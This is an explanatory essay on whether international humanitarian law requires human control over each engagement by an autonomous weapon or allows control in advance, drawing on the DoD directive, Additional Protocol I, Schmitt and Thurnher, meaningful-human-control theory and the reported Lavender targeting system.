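# Human control of autonomous weapons: over each engagement, or in advance

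## Autonomous weapons and the rules on attacks

A commander wants to destroy the radar vehicles that guide an enemy's air defences, but does not know where they are. She decides to use a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle over an area for hours. Before launch, her staff load a description of one type of radar vehicle and set the boundaries of the search area. Hours later, the munition's sensors pick up something that fits the description, and the munition dives into it and explodes. No human had seen that vehicle or approved the strike on it in particular, and nobody knew at launch that it was there.

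People disagree about when the law requires a human to control an autonomous weapon. One view is that a human must control each engagement (each use of force against a particular target) while it happens, either by deciding on it or by being able to stop it. The other is that a commander exercises the required control in advance, by choosing the type of target, the area and the time, and ordering the launch. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has no treaty rule specifically for these weapons, so both sides argue from the general rules on attacks, which diplomats agreed in the 1970s with human attackers in mind.

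### What makes a weapon autonomous

The usual starting point is an American policy document, Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops only the word "human". The definition does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the American categories rest mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets.

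The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes humanitarian law, uses much the same test. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The definition covers weapons described as "highly automated" as well as "fully autonomous", because the ICRC thinks both raise the same legal questions. Some participants at the meeting objected that the definition is so broad that it includes weapons states already regard as lawful, which would make it a poor basis for regulation.

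People in this debate also sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human *in* the loop, an operator picks the particular target and the weapon does the rest. For example, a pilot chooses the target of a "fire and forget" missile but does not guide it after release. The Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon picks and attacks its own targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon does this without an operator's oversight. The American definition of an autonomous weapon system covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, because a supervised weapon can also go ahead with an attack if its operator does nothing. Writers who mean only the unsupervised kind usually say "fully autonomous".

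Under the Department of Defense's 2023 definitions, the radar-hunting munition is autonomous, even though the commander named the type of vehicle it would attack. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, but the group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not qualify, so a model of radar vehicle would not either. If the munition flies without a link to its operators, the human is out of the loop. This classification helps the Pentagon decide which weapons need approval from its most senior officials, but it does not determine whether the strike is lawful.

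### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States is not a party, but it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 48 states the general duty, and Articles 51(2) and 52(1) prohibit outright attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An enemy air-defence radar easily meets this test, but the munition may have found something else, such as a weather radar on a truck. People are harder to classify than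 vehicles. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)), and an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt (Article 50(1)). The law also protects a soldier who surrenders or lies wounded, who may look much like any other soldier to a sensor.

An attack on a lawful target must still be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that attackers are judged on what they could foresee, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so somebody has to weigh lives against, for instance, a safer route for aircraft. Both the expected harm and the advantage can change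 while the munition is in the air. A radar in an empty field and the same radar beside a clinic match the same target description, but an attack may be proportionate in the first case and excessive in the second. The radar's military value can also drop from very high before an air raid to very little once the aircraft have returned. At launch the commander knows, at best, what sort of places lie inside the search area and how valuable the radars are likely to be over the next few hours.

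Article 57 requires practical steps known as precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods with a view to avoiding, or at least minimising, civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive. They must also give advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Article 57(2)(b) also applies after the planning stage. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that its target is not military or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. A pilot overhead could comply with this duty, but a commander who authorises an autonomous weapon's attacks in advance does any verification before there is a particular vehicle to check.

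### How the dispute began

In *Losing Humanity*, a report written with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. It argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that provide legal and other checks on the killing of civilians. It also argued that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm they did, so the law would deter less.

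Two days later the Department of Defense issued the first version of its directive, which contained no ban. It required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they did not select humans as targets. Other autonomous weapons that used lethal force needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before entering service.

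Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* in February 2013 with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He called a ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". His first complaint was that *Losing Humanity* had confused the law on weapons that are unlawful in themselves with the law on unlawful uses of lawful weapons. He also argued that humans can exercise the legally required judgement before the engagement.

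The law distinguishes between weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, which are prohibited even against enemy troops, and lawful weapons used unlawfully, such as a rifle fired at a civilian. Additional Protocol I has three main tests for whether a weapon is unlawful in itself. Article 35(2) prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. This test concerns the weapon's effect on the body, so it hardly matters who or what chose the target. Article 51(4)(b) prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Article 51(4)(c) prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires, and the standard example is a spreading infection.

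The argument over autonomy is mostly about whether the weapon can be aimed. Schmitt gives the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. They were inaccurate, but Iraq could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert. Firing them towards cities was unlawful because they could not reliably hit the military objectives there. By the same logic, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may be lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert but unlawful on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic.

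For Schmitt, an autonomous weapon fails this test only if no one could use it discriminately in any of the circumstances it is intended for. An anti-personnel weapon built for cities is therefore unlawful from the start if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. One built for empty places needs some means of keeping it there, such as a short range, a programmed boundary or a time limit.

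This seems right as a statement of existing law, and it means that a weapon is not illegal merely because the machine cannot distinguish military targets from civilians. It is a weaker answer to the call for a new treaty, because states may ban a weapon that has some lawful uses if they think the unlawful ones will be too common, as many did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. It also does not settle the case of the radar hunter. That munition is very likely a lawful weapon, but the commander must still have followed the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions when using it.

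### What armies field now

Schmitt also thought a ban was premature. "No such weapons have even left the drawing board," he wrote. He must have meant unsupervised weapons, because the same article lists supervised autonomous weapons already in service: the American Aegis at sea and Patriot on land, and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

Supervised defences of this kind are old and fairly well understood. At the ICRC's meeting in 2016, one speaker described C-RAM, which protects military bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its computer receives constant updates on civilian flight paths and works out where the system may fire. A commander decides when to switch the system on, watches it, and can switch it off. A speaker reported no collateral damage in eleven years. Iron Dome, however, had sometimes mistaken friendly aircraft for threats, and participants asked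 whether weapons this fast give an operator any real time to intervene. Still, these systems mostly shoot at incoming munitions. A mortar round in flight is plainly a lawful target, so they avoid much of the difficulty raised by the radar hunter.

The evidence from 2026 is less complete for weapons that operate without supervision. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development, and that senior American officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has any. But Elliot Winter, a lecturer in international law, writes in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* that the category now includes fielded hardware. His example is the Bullfrog, a counter-drone gun that the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. He says it detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at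 them. Because he describes automatic aiming rather than automatic firing, the example shows little about weapons that attack on their own.

Most of the pressure comes from Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones need a continuous link to an operator and are lost when jamming cuts it. A single strike with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, can take three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, and full autonomy would remove the need for the link.

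Bondar and Mande are less clear about whether anyone has got that far. They write that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, with the V2U. Later in the same paper they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". One way to reconcile the two statements is that "end-to-end" autonomy requires more than the Pentagon's definition does. An end-to-end autonomous drone receives only a goal, then plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike. A weapon can select and engage targets without doing all of that. Bondar and Mande do not make this distinction themselves, though, and the V2U is better evidence that Russia is trying than that it has succeeded.

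Armies increasingly rely on software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, and CSIS expects that such software will soon select and engage targets with no operator in the loop. Bondar and Mande's larger point is that the American definition of an autonomous weapon should explicitly cover this software, because an inventory of autonomous drones would miss where the decision to strike is increasingly made.

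The most direct report of unsupervised killing comes from the Ukrainian side. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024, searched for targets with onboard AI, and killed Russian soldiers without human input into the final decision. The claim comes from one man, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and became public only in June 2026, about two years after the reported attack. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it and officially says it fields no systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement. The claim may be hard to prove, because a drone that has cut its link may leave no video or operator's log.

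## What counts as an engagement, an attack and control

If the Chasiv Yar story is true, ten drones found and killed several soldiers after cutting their links. One lawyer could call this a single attack, which a human ordered when the drones took off. Another could count a separate attack on each soldier the drones went after, and say that no human decided on any of them. The two lawyers would agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as an attack. Much of the dispute about autonomous weapons is also about definitions. The law attaches its duties to an "attack", the policy debate is about "control", and people use both words in several ways.

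### How much one attack can contain

Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I of 1977 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Returning fire is therefore an attack, even by a gun that only fires in defence. The definition sets no limit on how long an attack may last, how much ground it may cover or how many things it may hit.

The American directive uses the word "engagement", which does not appear in the Protocol's rules on attacks. Engagements are usually easy to count, and one attack can contain many of them. If a battery fires forty shells at a line of trenches, hardly anyone would say that the gunners made forty attacks and had to assess proportionality forty times.

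The rest of the Protocol is inconsistent about whether one attack can have several objectives, so its wording can support either reading. Article 57 requires those who decide upon "an attack" to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which implies that one attack can have several. Yet the duty to cancel an attack applies when "the objective", in the singular, turns out not to be military. Article 57(3), on choosing between possible targets, also seems to imply a separate attack for each.

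Article 51(5)(a) is the nearest thing to a rule on counting attacks. It classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians as a single objective. Crimes of War, a guide to the laws of war, explains this as a ban on the kind of carpet bombing used in the Second World War. For example, if a town contains a barracks, a rail yard and a fuel depot, a bomber force may not bomb the whole area around them as if it were one target. The rule concerns the number of objectives, though, not the number of attacks, and it applies only where civilians are concentrated.

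### Five vehicles in two towns

A larger version of the radar-hunting munition might carry several small guided charges. A commander launches it once, at noon, with a description of one type of radar vehicle and a search area that includes two towns. By four o'clock it has destroyed three vehicles in one town and two in the other. These are five engagements, but are they one attack or five?

The strikes could count as one attack because the commander gave one order, under one plan, for the single purpose of opening a gap in the enemy's air defences. They could also count as five, since each vehicle stood in a different street with different people nearby, and the commander's information about the last street was four hours old when the weapon hit the vehicle there.

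Article 51(5)(a) is of limited help here. The vehicles within each town are separate and distinct, so the commander is not allowed to treat them as one objective. But the weapon finds each vehicle and fires a small charge at it, rather than blanketing the towns with explosives. A critic could answer that only the weapon distinguished between the vehicles, while the commander made a single judgement about "the radars in this district", and the law applies to commanders. The weapon's defenders have the better argument on the text, because the rule is about bombardment. But the rule exists because separate objectives among civilians need to be considered separately, and that reason applies here too.

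Whether the strikes count as one attack or five can change the result of the proportionality test. Suppose the commander expects no civilian deaths at four of the vehicles and six at the fifth, which is parked beside a market. If there are five attacks, she must weigh the six deaths against the destruction of one radar, and they may well be excessive. If there is one attack, she weighs them against the destruction of five radars and a safe route for her aircraft. At the ICRC meeting in 2016, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 warned of the same danger on a larger scale. He said that lawyers who assessed only the broad outcome of an operation could approve it even if it contained many actions that were violations in themselves.

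Moyes and the political scientist Heather Roff proposed a partial answer in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper for diplomats. They place the attack at the tactical level, the lowest level at which somebody has to make a legal judgement. They accept that one attack may involve several uses of force against several objects, but they oppose broadening the term "attack" to suit the technology. An autonomous weapon could strike objects of one class that are far apart, and the more places it visits, the less its commander is likely to know about each. In their view, a weapon must not go from one attack to the next without a new order and a new human legal judgement.

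They call it an open question how many kilometres or hours an attack may span. Moyes's example at the ICRC meeting was a group of fighting vehicles. A commander could reasonably assess the whole group at once if it were in a bounded area that she knew about. As the group spreads out, she knows less about its surroundings, and eventually a single assessment becomes unreasonable. Moyes did not think existing law could determine where that happens.

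Under Moyes's approach, an attack extends only as far as the commander's knowledge will support one assessment. This avoids the absurd results of two simpler ways of counting. If each launch were one attack, a single decision could cover a month of strikes by a weapon able to stay in the air that long. Counting every engagement as an attack would make an ordinary artillery barrage hundreds of attacks. Moyes's approach is a bit circular, because the law uses the attack to determine what the commander must assess. For the two towns, it probably gives at least two attacks, and perhaps five if the streets are very different.

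Counting the attacks only partly settles what control requires. A commander can order five air strikes at one morning meeting, and nobody doubts that she decided on each of them. So five attacks do not automatically require five decisions while the weapon is in flight. They require that only if nobody can decide on an attack before someone has identified the particular target. In that case, the munition must wait for approval before each new attack. Otherwise, the commander can approve all of them at noon, provided she has properly assessed both towns. If they count as one attack, she still has a duty to suspend it if it proves unlawful, and that duty lasts for the full four hours of the attack.

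### Distance in space, time and the causal chain

"Control" is at least as hard to define as "attack". In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, Smith (2016) observes that an engineer may think of sensors and motors in a feedback loop, while a lawyer thinks of a person with authority over an agent. To control something can mean to direct it or only to check it. Smith gives the example of two road traffic treaties that require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times. States amended one of them so that drivers meet the requirement if they can override the automated system or switch it off. But Smith notes that being able to control something is different from actually controlling it. An officer who watches an air-defence system and can switch it off has the ability to control it, but may never use that ability.

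People also object that autonomy puts humans too far from the killing, without saying what kind of distance they mean. There are at least three kinds, and they do not always occur together.

Physical distance between a person and a weapon is the most visible kind of distance and probably the least important. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone may sit on another continent, but she watches the target on a screen and decides when to fire, so she has contemporaneous control, meaning control during the engagement. A soldier who buries a landmine handles the weapon directly but has no control over who steps on it a year later. Roff complained in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024) that the early debate on autonomous weapons had been full of criticism of "drone warfare", although humans were piloting those drones.

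Distance in time is the gap between the last human decision and the strike. It matters because circumstances can change in the meantime. The number of hours alone is a poor measure of that change, because a market street can change more in ten minutes than a stretch of open sea does in a day.

Distance in the causal chain is the number of steps, by people or machines, between someone's act and the strike. The drone pilot's chain is short because she picks a truck and fires a missile at it. The chain for the weapon over the two towns is longer. Engineers chose the images that trained its software, staff loaded the description, the commander drew the boundary, and the software matched a shape in a street to the description. None of these people chose that vehicle. The number of steps doesn't determine the delay. One program can find a target, another assign a weapon and a third fire it, all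 within a second, while a time bomb has a short chain and a long delay.

### Tracking and tracing

Moyes coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and Article 36 has called for such control over "individual attacks". Many states and campaigners have since adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), the best-known philosophical account, does not measure control by any of the three distances.

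Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to run into the street and help someone, but be unable to act on those reasons because of the phobia. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result, because she knows what a coin toss is and chose to rely on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which humans decide and act, and turn the two requirements into conditions on the whole system.

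The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it is whether the system would still respond correctly if the facts were different. It must register children at the target if there are any and register none if there are none, and it must hold fire if the facts give the humans behind the weapon a reason not to attack. A system with a good record can still fail this test. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error by detecting snow, which happened to be in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a munition that recognised every radar vehicle in testing might be responding to desert paint.

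Tracing is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and can also see that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a drunk driver, who cannot control his car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. They also describe how a weapon can fail this condition without anyone meaning harm. The programmers might know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody would then have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility.

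Neither condition requires a human to act close to the time of the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that control need not be close in space or time, or be a proximate cause. Mark Roorda similarly argued that NATO's targeting procedures could keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control with no operator involved at the moment of attack. By contrast, Peter Asaro, a philosopher who opposes these weapons, holds that an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

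They do not share Roorda's confidence in existing procedures. A general may not understand a weapon even if a procedure requires her to. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what she would have to consider before using one, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could deactivate it at once. Their account allows advance control in principle, but they thought the robots of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons on a real battlefield. A robot that started attacks there without supervision would therefore not have been under meaningful human control.

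Tracking also depends on time. A system that tracked the commander's reasons would not attack a radar beside a clinic once her aircraft were safely home. A munition with no communications link can do that only if somebody foresaw the change and built in a response, such as an expiry time. The longer the flight, the more such changes somebody has to foresee.

A more serious limitation of the account, for lawyers, is that a weapon can be under meaningful control without its user complying with Article 57. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon is doing what she wants and she is plainly to blame. She can therefore have meaningful control in their sense while committing a war crime.

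### Mines, ship defences and fire-and-forget missiles

A naval mine lies in the water until a ship sets it off. Older types explode on contact, and newer ones react to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure. Months may pass between the last human decision and the explosion, and whoever laid the mine does not know which ship it will hit. States have not treated this as unlawful in itself. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines allows anchored contact mines only if they become harmless when they break loose, and drifting ones only if they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them".

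The sea mine is a weak precedent for the weapon over the two towns, though supporters of advance control can point to it. Under Article 49(3), the Protocol's detailed rules on attacks cover warfare at sea only where it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, so a minefield far from the coast falls mostly under the separate law of naval warfare. A contact mine is also very bad at tracking, since it would sink a hospital ship as readily as a destroyer. Human reasons affect the result only through the choice of where to lay it and the warnings given to shipping. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do think that arranging the surroundings can count towards control, and suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal with pedestrians might remain under control if it has separate lanes.

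Mines also make attacks harder to count. If a minefield sinks three ships in three months, it sounds odd to call the whole period one attack. But if each explosion is a separate attack, nobody decided on any of them at the time.

A warship's close-in defence is usually a radar-guided gun or a launcher for short-range missiles, and it shoots down incoming missiles just before they hit. An operator supervises it, as with C-RAM on land. But a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds. In that time the operator can hardly judge whether the object is a missile, let alone weigh whether to fire. She is present during the engagement, but the decisions that matter came earlier, when the commander turned the system on and someone set what it would shoot at. Roff and Moyes want some means of timely intervention, but they accept that another system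 may provide it where humans are too slow.

Few people object to ship defences, seemingly because their use is limited rather than because an operator can intervene. They target a narrow class of fast objects heading for the ship, usually with few civilians nearby, and run for limited periods. If the same gun fired automatically at people approaching a checkpoint, an operator with seven seconds to object would reassure almost nobody.

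A demand for control over each engagement can sensibly mean that a person decides to attack each target based on a recent look at it. A pilot who fires a fire-and-forget missile at a tank makes such a decision, but the commander over the two towns does not. Nobody can recall the missile after launch. Roff remarks that no weapon has ever been under physical control after release, "from slings to long bows to nuclear weapons", and a law requiring control until impact would prohibit nearly every projectile. A bus may still pull up beside the tank during the flight, but people presumably tolerate that risk because the flight is short.

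The pilot's decision is about a particular target and rests on fresh information, but an attack can have one of these features without the other. A missile that took two hours to reach a chosen vehicle would carry out a decision about a particular target, but on old information. A munition that searched a field for ten seconds, just after its operator had looked at the field, would have fresh information but no particular target. Anyone who says that a human must decide on each engagement needs to explain whether the problem is old information or the lack of a particular target. A shorter flight may be the answer to old information, but if the problem is the lack of a particular target, even ten seconds of searching is too much.

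### Lavender and the twenty-second check

A human can also approve every target while adding almost nothing to the decision. The best-known allegation of this kind is in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call that drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. Lavender, the system they described, is not a weapon. They said it used surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

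The officers said the army approved sweeping use of these lists about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. From then on, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence behind the name of a suspected junior militant. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and called himself "a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. A further check on expected civilian deaths followed, but the officers said it applied a fixed limit, at times 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. Other software then signalled when the man had entered his home, so that the air force could bomb it.

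The Israeli military denies most of this. In its statement, published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people eligible for attack. It says it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It also says its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each.

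Part of the military's denial is compatible with the officers' account, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. But their accounts of the software conflict. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that ranked people by their likeness to known militants and said that humans took the final decisions. The lecture fits the officers' account of the technology better than it fits the military's, though it does not show how carefully anyone checked the names. Tara John reported in CNN's *Israel is using artificial intelligence to help pick bombing targets in Gaza* that the military did not dispute that the tool existed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify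 the reports without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this does not show whether the checks took twenty seconds.

If the officers are right, a human decided on every target, much closer to the strike than anyone who lays a mine. But the decision fails the tracking test on the most important fact, whether the target was a militant. The officers said that a common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. If such a man had been on the line, the check would have had the same result, because he was still a man. The people with real influence over who died were those who had set, in advance, the score needed for a strike and the permitted number of civilian deaths.

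Roff and Moyes had already excluded this kind of approval in 2016, on the premise that pressing a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding, is not human control in any substantive sense. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute analysis by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, uses Lavender to argue against the American preference for "appropriate levels of human judgment". They argue that such a flexible standard can quickly shrink to nominal oversight when software produces more targets than people can examine. They rely on the reported account without confirming it, but their argument does not need every detail to be true, because any army with enough names and few enough officers would face the same pressure.

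### Whether the decision must come close to the strike

A human decision near the time of the strike is therefore not sufficient for control. It is harder to say whether one is necessary. Smith takes meaningful human control to imply that an "informed human decision to kill" is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. He adds that a machine could also hold a veto, for example by blocking a strike on a hospital. Whether a decision meets his standard depends largely on whether it is informed. An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has not made an informed decision, but a commander might have if she has watched an empty valley all morning and orders an attack on any tank that enters it in the next ten minutes.

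That suggests that control requires knowledge, and that deciding close to the time of the strike matters when the knowledge goes out of date, as it often does in a town. Nobody can know at noon whether a particular soldier will be surrendering at four, or whether a bus will be next to the radar. If the weapon cannot reliably detect these things at four, a human has to, and a decision close to the strike becomes necessary in practice. It may not be necessary in the empty valley.

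Mines and ship defences do not refute this, because the mine operates mostly outside the Protocol's detailed rules and the ship's gun fires at targets that are hard to mistake for civilians. But Asaro and others who insist on a human decision for each attack would not accept that the answer depends on how well the weapon can detect things. They think a person has to make the legal judgement even if a machine would detect everything a person would. That is a claim about whom the law addresses, which a definition of control cannot settle.

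## Schmitt's argument that human judgement can come before the engagement

Near the end of his 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, Schmitt acknowledges that a human "might not be in control of a particular engagement". He argues that someone would still be responsible for what the weapon does, because a human has to decide how to program it, and anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable for them.

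Schmitt was answering Human Rights Watch's question about whom to hold responsible if a fully autonomous weapon did the killing. He concedes that there may be no control over the engagement, but argues that responsibility does not depend on such control. He does not say that programming a weapon is a form of control over the engagement, or call the programmer a proximate cause of the strike.

This cannot show that using the weapon is lawful, because a commander could be responsible for every strike by an autonomous weapon and still have broken the law by launching it. Schmitt also needs to show that somebody made the judgements that distinction, proportionality and precautions require. The reply contains parts of this argument, and Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) set it out in full later that year in *Out of the Loop*, in a section on "subjectivity". Jeffrey Thurnher was a US Army officer who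 taught in Schmitt's department. Their article repeats the reply's sentence about control almost word for word, but adds "and when to launch it" to the statement that a human must decide how to program the system. The longer argument depends mostly on the decision to launch.

### Moving the judgement to an earlier stage

Some scholars had doubted that a machine could make the judgements the law calls for: how much a military advantage is worth, when civilian harm becomes excessive, whether a further check on the target is feasible, and how much doubt is too much. None of these questions has a correct numerical answer. Markus Wagner, whom Schmitt and Thurnher cite, concluded that armies could lawfully use autonomous weapons only "in the rarest of circumstances". Jonathan Herbach, whom they also cite, thought that keeping a human in the loop might be the only way to comply.

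Schmitt and Thurnher accept much of this. They agree that the law requires subjective judgements and that machines are unlikely to make them in the foreseeable future. They disagree about what follows. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The law on attacks requires subjective judgements.
2. Autonomous weapons cannot make them.
3. Humans can make them in advance, when they program the weapon and again when they order it into battle.
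4. During the engagement, the weapon only compares what its sensors detect with the criteria that humans have set.
5. So an attack can comply with the law even if no human judges the particular engagement.

The argument also depends on the premise that a judgement about a kind of target in a certain area can be good enough for each target the weapon finds there. They never quite state this premise, and say only that humans may make the judgement at a different stage.

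The first step is programming, when someone considers what the weapon may encounter and chooses thresholds beyond which it will not attack. If the thresholds are fixed, this happens during development, perhaps years before anyone uses the weapon. If they are adjustable, staff can choose them shortly before launch or, in some cases, change them by radio during the flight.

Schmitt and Thurnher call the order to send the weapon into battle the "decisive juncture". The commander has to understand the weapon's range, blast radius and other physical limits, and the value judgements that other people have built into it. She should adjust those values to suit the circumstances if she can; otherwise, she must decide whether the weapon will perform lawfully where she is sending it with the values it has. The legal test is whether her decision was reasonable, which depends on how many features of the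 place the weapon could evaluate and how accurately, how fast conditions were changing, and whether the weapon's thresholds were right for the place.

After launch, the thresholds act as "shut-down criteria", which determine when the weapon breaks off or asks an operator for guidance. Schmitt and Thurnher compare them to rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may fire and are often stricter than the law. Suppose an order forbids firing within 200 metres of a hospital. The officer who wrote it has already made a legal judgement, so a soldier who measures the distance does not have to make one.

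The second premise was partly a forecast, and Schmitt and Thurnher made an exception for "revolutionary change" in artificial intelligence. The premise has held up fairly well for the weapon's own software. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expects that for the foreseeable future these weapons will do only some of the work of selecting targets, such as matching an object to a profile, partly because a weapon has far less processing capacity than a headquarters. Better software would not refute Schmitt and Thurnher, because a machine that could weigh military advantage well would only reduce the need for humans to make that judgement before the engagement.

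### Presetting civilian harm and doubt

The proposal is easiest to follow for proportionality, which has two parts. The first is an estimate of civilian harm, for which some armed forces already have a standard procedure called the collateral damage estimate methodology. Staff estimate the likely number of casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the chance that civilians are in nearby buildings, and what those buildings are made of. The higher the number, the more senior the officer who must approve the strike. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that programmers could make a weapon perform a similar analysis.

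Military advantage, the other half, is harder to assess because it depends on the situation. A tank firing on friendly troops matters more than the same tank far behind the front. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore want a human to assess it beforehand, by setting the maximum number of civilian casualties the weapon may cause when attacking a tank. In intense fighting, they suggest, "valuing an enemy tank at one civilian would generally be reasonable". They do not claim that one is the correct number. The figure does not need "surgical precision", because the law gives commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement and requires only that they be reasonable.

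They changed their minds on whether the limit may be fixed. In the February reply, Schmitt wrote that human operators must be able to adjust it to the phase of the war and the area, and that the basic figure must also be very conservative. In the later article, they require only one of the two, so a fixed limit is acceptable if it is low enough. If destroying a tank would not justify any civilian deaths at that point in the war, the commander does not deploy the weapon with the fixed limit. They also anticipate software that adjusts the limit itself, for example by raising it for a tank in a large group or changing it according to whether the tank is moving towards or away from the front.

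Doubt about the target can be handled in much the same way. The law does not require certainty, but on Schmitt and Thurnher's reading it forbids an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. Software could use sensor data to estimate the probability that a person is a lawful target. The estimate would fall if the person were the size of a child and rise if the person were firing a weapon. The autonomous weapon would hold fire if too much doubt remained. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that measuring doubt like this will be "highly challenging", but they see one advantage over soldiers, since a machine has no life to protect and can wait until somebody shoots at it.

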